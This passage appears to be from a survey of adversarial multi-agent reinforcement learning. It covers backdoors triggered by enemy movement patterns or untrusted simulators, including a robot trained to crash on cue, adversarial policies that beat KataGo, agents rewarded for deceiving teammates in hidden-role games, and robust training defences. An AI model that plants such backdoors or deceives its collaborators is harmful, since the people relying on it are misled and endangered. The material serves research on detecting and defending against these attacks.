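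The effect is large and consistent across methods and maps, so the backdoor almost certainly works in this simulator. Fang and colleagues did not test the same enemy movement against a team without the backdoor, but an enemy is unlikely to win the battle by spending five steps on a set pattern. It is less clear how much of the damage comes from misleading the teammates. When the researchers rewarded the agent only for changing its teammates' next actions, the win rate fell by 16 per cent, compared with 84 per cent when they rewarded it only for leading teammates towards failure.

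The attack needs far more access than camouflage does, because the attacker alters the agent's rewards and trains its network. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to alter rewards. Its attacker supplies the simulator in which somebody else trains a single agent, and can neither see nor change the rewards. If the trigger appears in the agent's observations and the agent does not take the action the attacker wants, the simulator carries out random moves for several steps, which usually earn little. If the agent does take that action, the simulator carries out one of the agent's normal actions instead. The agent learns that the attacker's action is the safe response to the trigger.

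Rathbun and colleagues transferred such a policy to a real wheeled robot at a crossing. The robot let a second robot pass when the trigger was absent, but accelerated and crashed into it when the trigger was present. As in the attacks of Lu and colleagues, the attacker did not tamper with the rewards. The agent learned the wrong behavior because the attacker had corrupted the link between what it saw and what followed.

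A trigger can also be a physical object. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes printable patterns that set off a backdoor in a real robot, although the attacker controls what the camera sees but not the robot's other sensors. The attack resembles camouflage because it uses a visible pattern, but it again involves only one learner.

A visible trigger can look ordinary. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) discusses *in-distribution triggers*, which combine ordinary features in a way that almost never occurs naturally. The enemy unit's movement in *StarCraft* is a trigger of this type. A defender who does not know the combination has little idea what to look for.

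MARNet, an older attack, may be the multi-agent backdoor closest to camouflage. According to Fang and colleagues, it plants a backdoor in every agent of a cooperative team, and each agent takes a harmful action as soon as it observes the trigger. If all the agents can see the same trigger, one altered object is enough to make them all act harmfully at once.

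## Adversaries that look like ordinary players

In the *StarCraft* backdoor, an ordinary-looking enemy unit made a team fail by moving in a set pattern, but only because the attacker had trained one of the team's agents to respond to that pattern. Trained networks also have harmful responses that nobody planted, and a hostile player can learn to provoke them.

Three kinds of hostile player are easy to confuse. A disguised adversary in the strict sense copies the appearance of something else, as a flailer in the boat race would if it took on the paddlers' colour. A player with a *hidden role* doesn't need to copy an appearance, because all players look alike whatever their goals. A player with an *adversarial policy* may be fully visible and look nothing like a friend, but its movements lead the victim's network to choose bad actions.

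Different tests identify which of these is harming the victims. If victims recover when they see the player's real look, the cause was the copied appearance. If they recover when they learn its role, the cause was missing information. If they do better when they can't see the player at all, its movements were disrupting their networks. The experiments in this section are about hidden roles and adversarial policies, and no attacker in them chooses its own colour or shape.

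### Opponents that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots in two-player games. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo Humans, a robot wins if it is still standing after its opponent falls, and Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

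Each robot receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints, but it has no camera. Painted camouflage would therefore have no effect, and an opponent can influence what the victim observes only by moving.

Other researchers had already trained the victims by *self-play*, in which an agent practises against earlier versions of its opponent, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues kept each victim's policy fixed and trained a new opponent against it. A fixed victim is in effect part of the environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary learning problem for one agent:

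T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v), where the victim's policy selects a_v in state s.

Here T gives the probabilities of the next state when both players act, and T_α gives them from the adversary's point of view. The adversary can play the victim any number of times but has no access to the weights of the victim's network. It receives a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training.

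In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker falls to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up. The runner usually falls over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers tested a *masked* victim, a runner that used the same network but received constant values in place of the blocker's joint positions.

| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a masked runner |
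|---|---|---|
| Normal trained opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial policy | 86% | 1% |

Masking hurts the runner against a normal blocker because the runner can no longer see what to avoid. Against the adversary, the runner almost always loses without masking and almost always wins with it. The unmasked runner therefore loses because of how its network responds to accurate information about the adversary's body, not because that body physically obstructs it.

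A player in Sumo Humans loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less often than the best normal opponents.

To produce these results, the adversary's behaviour had to be well chosen as well as unfamiliar. Gleave and colleagues also tried opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests, but 30 to 50 per cent in Kick and Defend, possibly because a goalkeeper also wins when the kicker misses.

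The adversary won far less often in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, because an ant's joint positions give the adversary only 15 numbers to manipulate, compared with 24 for a humanoid. However, a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

Further training helped the runner only against the adversary it had trained with, whose win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. A runner trained only against this adversary lost its skill against normal opponents. Training against both worked better, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent. When the researchers repeated the attack, new adversaries won at least as often as the first had. These adversaries lay where the runner would trip over them, so the extra training may have removed some of the confusion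 but left a physical weakness.

The adversaries in these experiments disrupted their victims through movement, without disguising themselves. A camouflage attack makes a victim misperceive its surroundings, but the runner observed accurately and still acted badly, so sensors that see through disguises would not have helped it.

### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

The robots' skills were limited, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones, and capture a group of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding it.

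KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in *visits* per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its own search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attacker had to be able to run that network on any position. The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against a KataGo that played without search. It did so by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. With a rule against such passes, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the same adversary.

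Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the protected version and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

This *cyclic attack* won 97.3 per cent of games against the unprotected KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games with 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, so it is not a better player overall. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo.

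Both Go players see the whole board and know that the other is trying to win, so there is no false appearance or hidden role. As with the robots, the adversary creates true observations that the victim's network evaluates incorrectly. The masked test is impossible here because a player that could not see its opponent's stones could not play Go.

The weakness also extends beyond one network and one exact set of inputs. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. The adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never trained against.

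### Defences that stop the last attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 search visits per move. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

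Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. They attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on more of these hand-made positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary searched for an attack and KataGo then trained against it, playing 18 per cent of its games in each round against the latest adversary. Finally, they built a Go program with a different kind of network, a *vision transformer*, to see whether the usual design caused the weakness.

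| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the victim | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, network of December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, network of December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, network of May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
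| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then cannot take one back because a rule forbids repeating positions. The attack used about 6 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's training.

The defences partly worked. KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, and more search made several attacks less successful. The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81 to 4 per cent when the victim's visits rose from 512 to 4,096. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won 27 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, down from 65 per cent at 4,096.

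However, the networks didn't learn a general defence against cyclic attacks. The new attacks vary the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and Tseng and colleagues judge that a person could defend against all the variants equally easily. Since the vision transformer also failed, they suspect that self-play is the cause. An agent that practises only against players like itself may never encounter positions that such players avoid. They did not test this explanation by training without self-play.

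The study's peer-reviewed version, Tseng (2025), includes no KataGo network newer than May 2024, so the results don't settle how a later one would perform. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) still cited the win rate of more than 97 per cent as evidence that multi-agent policies are vulnerable. It also describes MADRID, a method that searches, without first training an adversary, for many different situations in which a policy fails. Such a search might help with a problem Tseng and colleagues identified, which is that finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them.

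Recent work has also moved beyond two-player games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains neutral agents, which belong to neither side, to make a victim fail. Its tests include *StarCraft II*. PATROL, an existing defence, worked only in a strictly competitive game with one victim and one adversary, when the defender knew the adversary in advance. Those conditions are hard to meet in an open system, where a bystander may be the attacker.

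### Crewmates and an impostor

Adversarial policies work on victims that know who their opponent is, but in a *hidden-role game* the majority do not know which players belong to a smaller hostile group. The group's members usually do. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this definition for games such as Among Us, where crewmates have to find the impostors.

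Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) built a similar game for learning agents, *Hidden Agenda*. Four crewmates collect fuel cells for their ship while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. The game assigns colours at random in each episode, so a player's colour doesn't reveal its role, but it does identify the player until the episode ends, as a badge does in the boat race.

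A vote begins when a crewmate outside the beam's reach sees the impostor fire, or after 200 time steps without a vote. Players can see one another's votes and change their own for 25 time steps. Any player who receives at least half of the final votes goes to jail. The crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or jailing the impostor, and the impostor wins when only one crewmate is still active.

Kopparapu and colleagues trained five deep networks together for a billion time steps, with one of them always playing the impostor. They first used A3C with a memory, one of the set-ups from the boat race. In all ten runs, the agents settled into a pattern where the impostor usually won by freezing crewmates. The crewmates could observe everything they needed to identify the impostor, but did not learn to use that information well.

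The researchers then gave the learners extra help during training. The part of the network that estimates future reward received every player's role and distance, and another part had to predict the roles from the agent's memory. None of this information was available to the agents when they chose their actions. The results now varied between runs:

| Usual ending after training | Runs out of ten |
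|---|---|
| The impostor freezes the crewmates | 5 |
| The crewmates vote the impostor out | 3 |
| The crewmates deliver enough fuel | 2 |

In the runs that the crewmates came to dominate, their role predictions improved early. By the end of training, the predictions were about equally good in all runs, presumably because the impostors had learned to behave less conspicuously.

In runs where the crewmates won by delivering fuel, they formed two pairs whose members stayed close together and tended to vote alike. Human players use a similar strategy, relying on a partner as protection and as a witness. The crewmates could still vote against an innocent player. In one game, the impostor tried to freeze the pink crewmate and missed. The others could not tell which of the two had fired, and they jailed the pink crewmate. The impostor then missed another target, and they voted it out.

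The same five agents always played together in the same roles, so the crewmates may have learned to recognise one impostor's habits instead of hostile behaviour in general. Kopparapu and colleagues acknowledge that the impostor has to hide such habits, but they do not report a test with an unfamiliar impostor.

### Rewarding an agent for misleading others

Hidden Agenda's impostor had no direct reward for seeming innocent. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) tested such a reward in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*. In their game, Rescue the General, four blue soldiers have to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green soldier harvests wood. Only the red soldier can see the others' teams. Each soldier also has an individual colour, so the others can track what it has done.

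The reward for deception uses *Bayes' rule*, a formula for revising a belief after new evidence. An observer should multiply its belief that a soldier is red by

ρ = π_red(a) / [ π_red(a) P(red) + π_green(a) P(green) + π_blue(a) P(blue) ].

The numerator of ρ is the probability that a red soldier would take action a. The denominator is the probability that a soldier whose team is unknown would take it, given the observer's current beliefs. The red soldier gets a bonus of −log ρ, which is positive when its action makes it look less red.

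Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a blue soldier thinks a stranger has a 20 per cent chance of being red, 20 per cent of being green and 60 per cent of being blue. The stranger walks towards a tree, which 60 per cent of green soldiers would do here but only 10 per cent of red or blue ones. Then ρ is 0.1 / (0.02 + 0.12 + 0.06) = 0.5, so the belief that the stranger is red falls from 20 to 10 per cent. If the stranger is in fact red, it earns a bonus of 0.69. If it had instead fired at another soldier, which 30 per cent of red soldiers would do and 10 per cent of green or blue ones, ρ would have been 2.14 and the belief would have risen to 43 per cent.

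In practice, the red soldier also has to estimate what each observer knows. For example, a shot at the general is strong evidence against the shooter only if the observer knows the shooter can see the general.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the bonus and four without it. Blue gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.617 when red received the bonus, compared with 0.707 without it. Both figures have a margin of error of 0.07 to 0.08, so the difference is only suggestive.

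The researchers also say that deceived blue soldiers did worse than they would have by guessing from team sizes, which would give 0.659. That figure is also within the margin of error, and it is hard to reproduce because the stated team sizes and averaging method give about 0.45. If the lower number is right, the blue soldiers still learned something from watching.

Deception raised red's average score only from −8.7 to −7.2 on a scale from −10 to 10, so red still lost most of the time. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. The green soldier learned to deceive even though it received no reward for doing so. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red's imitation of green made blue hostile to green soldiers, including the real one, which then had to hide what it was.

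Deception in Rescue the General starts with hidden roles. With the bonus, red also learns to imitate the behaviour of other teams, but its appearance never changes. A red soldier that walks towards a tree to seem green is not searching for the general, whereas a change in appearance need not interrupt the search.

Newer agents built on language models can also learn to infer roles. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models from the Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek families to identify hidden teams from game transcripts. Their accuracy improved in both Avalon and Werewolf, two games of discussion and voting, but training on the outcomes of whole Avalon games remained unstable. Hidden Agenda had a similar result, where learners needed a separate role-prediction task because wins and losses alone provided too little training signal.

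### A team with one possible traitor

A cooperative team faces the same problem if an attacker takes control of one member. The member looks the same as before, so its teammates can judge it only by its behaviour. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) models this as a *Bayesian game*, in which each player has a *type* that the others cannot observe.

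At the start of an episode, each agent i receives a type θᵢ, which is 0 if it is cooperative and 1 if it is hostile. The adversary's policy π̂ᵢ replaces the agent's own policy πᵢ if the agent is hostile:

policy in effect = (1 − θᵢ) πᵢ + θᵢ π̂ᵢ.

Each cooperative agent remembers what it has observed and done, its history H, and maintains a belief P(θ | H) about who is hostile. It revises this belief by Bayes' rule and chooses actions in the light of it. The aim is to find policies that achieve

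the maximum over π of Σ P(θ | H) × [ the minimum over π̂ of V_θ(s) ].

For each possible assignment of types θ, the minimum gives the outcome under the hostile agent's most harmful behavior. The sum weights these outcomes by the agents' current belief. According to Li and colleagues, earlier robust methods in effect kept the initial probabilities for the whole episode, so a team had to find one compromise between trusting its members and guarding against them.

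Suppose an agent starts with a 10 per cent belief that a certain teammate is hostile. A cooperative teammate joins the team's attack on a chosen enemy 80 per cent of the time, and a hostile one 20 per cent of the time. (This example is also invented.) If the teammate holds its fire, the belief becomes

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 31 per cent.

If it holds its fire again, the belief rises to 64 per cent, and after a third time to 88 per cent.

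The agent must now choose between retreating, which is worth 0 points, and advancing under the teammate's protection, which is worth 10 points if the teammate is cooperative and −20 if it is hostile. If p is the agent's belief that the teammate is hostile, the expected value of advancing is 10 − 30p, so the agent should advance while p is below one third. It still advances after one suspicious action but retreats after two. If it never updated its belief, advancing would seem to be worth 7 points however often the teammate failed to help.

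A deployed agent can't do this calculation exactly because it has no access to its teammates' policies. Li and colleagues therefore train a network to estimate the belief from the agent's history, using the true types as labels. A network with memory could in principle learn the same inference without these labels, since the belief depends only on the history, but training the estimator separately makes the inference easier to learn.

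The experiments used a simple game defined by a table of payoffs, a food-gathering game for four players, and a *StarCraft* battle of four soldiers against three. After training, the researchers fixed the team's policies and trained a worst-case adversary to control one member. They repeated this for every member and for five training runs. The method came close to the highest reward achievable under attack in all three games, and did as well as agents that knew the true types. Over a wider range of attacks, its average reward was higher than the other methods' by about 6 per cent in the first two games and 25 per cent in *StarCraft*.

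The comparison with agents that knew the true types corresponds to the test for a hidden role. Agents that were told who was hostile did no better than agents that had to estimate it, so the estimates apparently contained the information the agents needed in these games.

One of the *StarCraft* battles also shows an adversary's action that looks like help. The team had trained against hostile teammates but did not estimate beliefs. When the adversary advanced, two damaged teammates retreated, apparently because they expected it to protect them. This exposed a third teammate, which the enemy killed at once. The adversary needed no false appearance because it had been a teammate, and its advance was misleading because cooperative soldiers make the same move when they come to help. Li and colleagues inferred the teammates' expectations from watching the battle and did not test this inference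 with masked observations.

The theory guarantees that, as an episode becomes arbitrarily long, policies that use beliefs do at least as well as policies that do not, because the beliefs approach the truth. A battle may end well before this guarantee applies. Li and colleagues also assume that there is only one attacker and that no agent changes type during an episode.

A patient adversary could exploit the time the team needs to become suspicious. In the example, the agent expects a hostile teammate to join the attack only 20 per cent of the time, so a single joined attack lowers the agent's belief that the teammate is hostile from 10 to about 3 per cent. A hostile teammate does no harm while it cooperates, but it can wait to hold its fire until the agent depends on it most. The agent would then advance and lose 20 points. If the teammate had joined one attack before it held its fire, that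 belief would rise only to 10 per cent, so the agent would advance again the next time.

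## Training agents to depend less on appearance

An agent that watches its partners may need several observations to detect deception, and it may already have been harmed by then. Designers can instead train the agent so that a false appearance does less harm even if the agent never checks it. They can train it against an attacker that falsifies its observations, or vary what it sees during training so that no single visible cue always accompanies reward.

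### An attacker in the training loop

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It adds an attacker to an ordinary decision process, along with a set B(s) of all the apparent states that the attacker may show when the true state is s. Each time step has three stages:

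1. The attacker sees the true state s and picks an apparent state ν(s) from B(s).
2. The agent sees only ν(s) and chooses an action by its policy π.
3. The environment determines the reward and the next state from s.

Camouflage creates the same mismatch between true and apparent states. The main differences are that Zhang and colleagues' process has only one victim and that they normally restrict B(s) to states close to s, such as those within a sensor's margin of error.

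An ordinary decision process always has a single policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a policy may not exist under attack. The example of the red and blue rooms with two levers, from the discussion of training-time attacks, shows why. The left lever gives 10 points in the red room, and the right lever gives 10 in the blue room. Suppose the attacker can make either room look like the other.

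| Policy | Worst result in the red room | Worst result in the blue room |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the appearance | 0 | 0 |
| Always pull left | 10 | 0 |
| Always pull right | 0 | 10 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 5 |

No policy guarantees 10 points in both rooms, so the agent has to trade points in one room for points in the other. A policy without randomness can't guarantee even 5 in both. Tossing a coin protects the agent against attack, but when nobody is attacking, the agent earns only 5 points on average, half of what a trusting agent would earn.

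Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage:

largest loss of value ≤ α × largest change in action probabilities,

where the change is the one that the attacker can cause by replacing s with another state from B(s), and α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest possible reward. The limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, although the agent can never collect more than 100 discounted points. The formula therefore guarantees something only if the action probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point.

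Its practical use is to guide training. The training method adds a penalty for the largest change in behaviour that any apparent state in B(s) can cause. In the Atari game *Pong*, an attacker who could change each pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range reduced a standard agent's score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. An agent trained with the penalty still scored 21. On a simulated humanoid robot, the penalty also raised the reward without an attack, from about 5,270 to 6,620.

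### Taking turns

The penalty makes a network respond more smoothly, but some policies are fragile even without a network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that uses an exact table of values to cross a grid with traps. An attacker who can shift the agent's apparent position by one square makes it walk into a trap repeatedly.

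They therefore train the agent and the attacker in alternation:

1. Hold the attacker fixed and let the agent play. The agent records the apparent states, its actions and its rewards, and improves its policy.
2. Hold the agent fixed and let the attacker play. For each true state, the attacker's network proposes a change, which the program trims to fit within B(s). The attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
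3. Repeat both steps, so that each learns against a recent version of the other.

When the attacker is fixed, the agent has incomplete information about its true state, but earlier observations can help it work out what that state is. In the grid example, a policy with only eight memory states almost eliminated the harm, although the attacker in that test could not adapt to the new policy.

The trap grid resembles the ring game of Lu and colleagues, where a disguise makes each position look like its neighbour. The victims in the ring game have no memory, so its results don't show whether memory would protect them.

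Zhang and colleagues tested the full method, which combines alternating training, a memory and the penalty, on four simulated robots. Each pair of numbers gives the average reward without an attack and under the strongest attack they tried.

| Robot | Standard training | Penalty only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
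| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The full method was the most robust on every robot. It reduced ordinary reward by 6 to 14 per cent on three of them and did not reduce it on Hopper, whereas the penalty alone halved ordinary reward on HalfCheetah. Adding memory without an attacker in training did little for robustness, and it made the HalfCheetah agent slightly worse under attack. Training against a weak attacker could also make an agent less robust. Hopper trained with an earlier method of that kind scored 291 points under the strongest attack, fewer than with standard training.

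These results are more than five years old, and each robot was the only learner. The attackers altered sensor readings slightly, so none of the tests involved a decoy or a disguised agent.

### Planning for the worst

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) describes a more direct way to use B. The agent considers every true state that could lie behind what it observes, and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad:

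chosen action = the action a with the largest value of [ the minimum of Q(s, a) over all s near the observed state ],

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in the true state s.

This caution can greatly reduce an agent's reward if one possible true state can be fully disguised as another, though it has little effect if the states are nearly alike. In the earlier game of treasures and traps, approaching a treasure earns 10 points and approaching a trap loses 10. If any apparent treasure could be a trap, the worst result is −10 for approaching and 0 for walking away, so a fully pessimistic agent never approaches anything and scores 0. Over 1,000 rounds, a trusting agent would earn 5,000 points without an attack and 3,000 if 40 per cent of the traps looked like treasures.

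The method is designed for a single agent, and it cannot give a worst case less weight when that case is rare. A defender who knows that few objects are decoys would do better to weight the outcomes by their probability.

### Robust policies for a team

When there are several agents, each can perceive a different false state. Han, Su and colleagues extended the model to a *state-adversarial Markov game* in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022). Each agent has its own attacker, which picks, from a limited set, the state that agent perceives. The agents share one reward, and the attackers try to minimise it.

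Han and colleagues prove that a team may have no policy that is best in every state, just as a single agent may not. There may also be no robust *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent could gain by changing its policy alone and no attacker could do more harm by changing its own.

They therefore set the weaker goal of maximising the average worst-case reward over the possible starting states. If there are finitely many states and actions, some policy always achieves this maximum. In the lever game, suppose 70 per cent of rounds start in the red room. Always pulling left then guarantees an average of 7 points, the most any policy can guarantee, but the agent scores nothing in the blue room.

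*Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) restates a proof by He and colleagues that Nash equilibria exist in some versions of the game. According to Han and colleagues, the proof assumes that the attackers map true states to apparent states one to one, as the permutation attack does. A decoy violates this assumption because it makes a worthless object look the same as a valuable one.

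*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) gives a newer proof that a robust equilibrium exists in a class of games with possibly infinitely many states. This proof doesn't help with disguises either, because it deals with uncertainty about how the environment responds to actions, while camouflage falsifies what the agents observe.

Han and colleagues train agents and attackers together, and report better results than existing methods under both random and hostile changes to observations. Zhou and Liu (2022), in *RoMFAC*, instead penalize an agent according to how much its action changes when its observation is altered. They report that their agents remain competitive when nobody interferes, so the penalty appears to do little harm to ordinary performance. *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (2023) considers cooperative teams in which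 the attacker may reach only some of the agents. All three papers study altered observations of the state, not objects built to be mistaken for something else.

### Why a shared disguise is a special case

A per-agent attacker, who can show each agent a different false picture, can also show them all the same one. Any guarantee against per-agent attacks therefore covers camouflage that uses the same set of false pictures. For example, if a team is certain to keep at least 80 points whatever picture each member sees, it also keeps at least 80 when all members see the same picture.

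This conclusion applies only to a guarantee over all permitted pictures. Most deep-learning experiments report only how a team performed against the attackers the researchers tried. Those attackers may never have shown every agent the same false picture, so a good score against them does not prove that the team would withstand a disguise that all its agents see.

The disguise must also lie within the permitted set of changes, and a full disguise usually doesn't. The *Pong* agent withstood changes of 1/255 in every pixel, but painting a black object white changes its pixels by 255 times that amount. On the simulated robots, the limits were between 0.05 and 0.15 on a normalised scale. These limits cover small changes across the whole observation, but camouflage can make a large change to one part of it.

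The definition of B(s) doesn't require the changes to be small, so a defender could include every state that an attacker could imitate by repainting the objects it owns. But a policy that must be safe under all those disguises may have to treat treasures and traps alike, as the pessimistic agent does. The defender therefore needs a realistic list of disguises, not just a larger limit on the size of a change.

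Training against per-agent attacks may also make a team more cautious than it needs to be against camouflage. If teammates could each be seeing something different, they have reason not to rely on one another's choices. If the same disguise fools them all, they could still coordinate, although on the wrong target. Training only against shared disguises might preserve more of this coordination, but it would leave the team open to attacks on individual sensors.

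Lu and colleagues test no defence against their camouflage attack in their conference paper, and no published defence appears to have been tested against it since. Researchers could run such a test even on the paper's small board. They could compute the best team policy against a known set of disguises, then measure how much that policy reduces the team's performance when there is no attacker.

### Varying what objects look like

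Much of the harm from decoys comes from spurious cues, so another defence is to make those cues unreliable during training. If the coins in the earlier colour-and-shape example came in colours 1 and 5 and were all worth 10 points, only the weights (0, 10) would fit. The agent would then ignore colour and value the coloured disc at 0 instead of 9.

*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) reviews several ways to make agents that learn from images depend less on appearance. Designers can randomise the look of a simulated scene, crop or otherwise alter each image, or pass it through a random filter that changes its colours and textures. The reward stays the same, so the network is less likely to link reward to the features that vary.

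Training an agent to ignore features of appearance makes it perform worse if those features carry information it needs. For example, if gold coins are worth 10 points and copper coins are worth 1, and they differ only in colour, an agent that ignores colour has to value both at the average, which is 5.5 if they are equally common. Designers therefore have to know which features are irrelevant before they randomise them in training.

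Bertoin and Rachelson's method, CLOP, alters features inside the network instead of pixels. An image network turns a picture into a coarse grid, in which each cell describes one area of the picture. During training only, CLOP visits the cells in random order and sometimes swaps one with a direct neighbour. The idea is that if jumping is the right move, it usually remains right when everything on the screen shifts slightly.

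CLOP was first tested on image recognition. A network trained on one collection of handwritten digits recognised 81.6 per cent of those in another collection, and CLOP raised this to 91.2 per cent. Accuracy on the training digits fell by only 0.1 percentage points. In video games with computer-generated levels, CLOP agents reportedly coped better with visual changes than agents trained with competing methods.

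CLOP is better suited to countering misleading backgrounds than decoys. It swaps the positions of feature cells without changing their contents, so a cell that encodes "gold" still does after the swap. An agent trained this way could learn to value gold wherever it appears, and a gold-painted decoy would still attract it.

### Recombining what the agent has seen

In *Seeing is not Believing* (2023), Ding, Shi and colleagues address spurious cues without requiring the designer to name them. In their example, a self-driving car learns in a city where traffic is heavy by day and light at night. Brightness and traffic both depend on the daily routine of the city's inhabitants, which the car doesn't observe, and neither causes the other. A policy that treats darkness as a sign of light traffic may fail when a special event fills the roads at night.

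They call the hidden influence a *confounder*, written c. Each part i of the next state depends on the present state, the action and the confounder:

next sᵢ ~ Pᵢ( · | s, a, c), with c drawn from a distribution P_c.

The aim is to find the policy with the highest reward under the worst distribution of c within a given distance of P_c. Unlike in the state-adversarial process, an optimal policy always exists here. The agent observes its state correctly but does not know which combinations of features it will meet.

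The algorithm, RSC-SAC, has to imitate changes in a confounder that it cannot observe:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. In a fixed share of the stored examples, the program replaces one feature of the state. It takes the new value from another example that differs as much as possible in that feature and as little as possible in all the others.
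3. A learned model predicts the reward and the next state that would follow from the altered example. The training of this model penalises every link between variables, which encourages it to drop inputs it doesn't need.
4. The agent learns from a mixture of original and altered examples through *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

To choose the replacement for feature i, the program looks for the example k with the largest ratio

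(difference in feature i)² / (sum of squared differences in the other features).

As an invented example, suppose the stored state is a bright day with 8 cars, and brightness is 1 by day and 0 at night. A night with 6 cars differs by 2 cars, which gives 1/2² = 0.25, and a night with 1 car differs by 7, which gives 1/7² = 0.02. The program therefore takes the brightness of the night with 6 cars and creates a night with 8 cars, a combination the agent has never encountered.

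Ding and colleagues built eight tasks, four in a driving simulator and four with a simulated robot arm. In half of the tasks, the misleading feature, such as brightness, is irrelevant. In the others, both features matter but appear in new combinations, such as the positions of a door and its handle. The researchers trained the agents with one correlation and tested them after changing it. Scores are scaled so that ordinary SAC earns 1 in the unchanged task.

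| Task | SAC, changed | Alternating training, changed | RSC-SAC, changed | RSC-SAC, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

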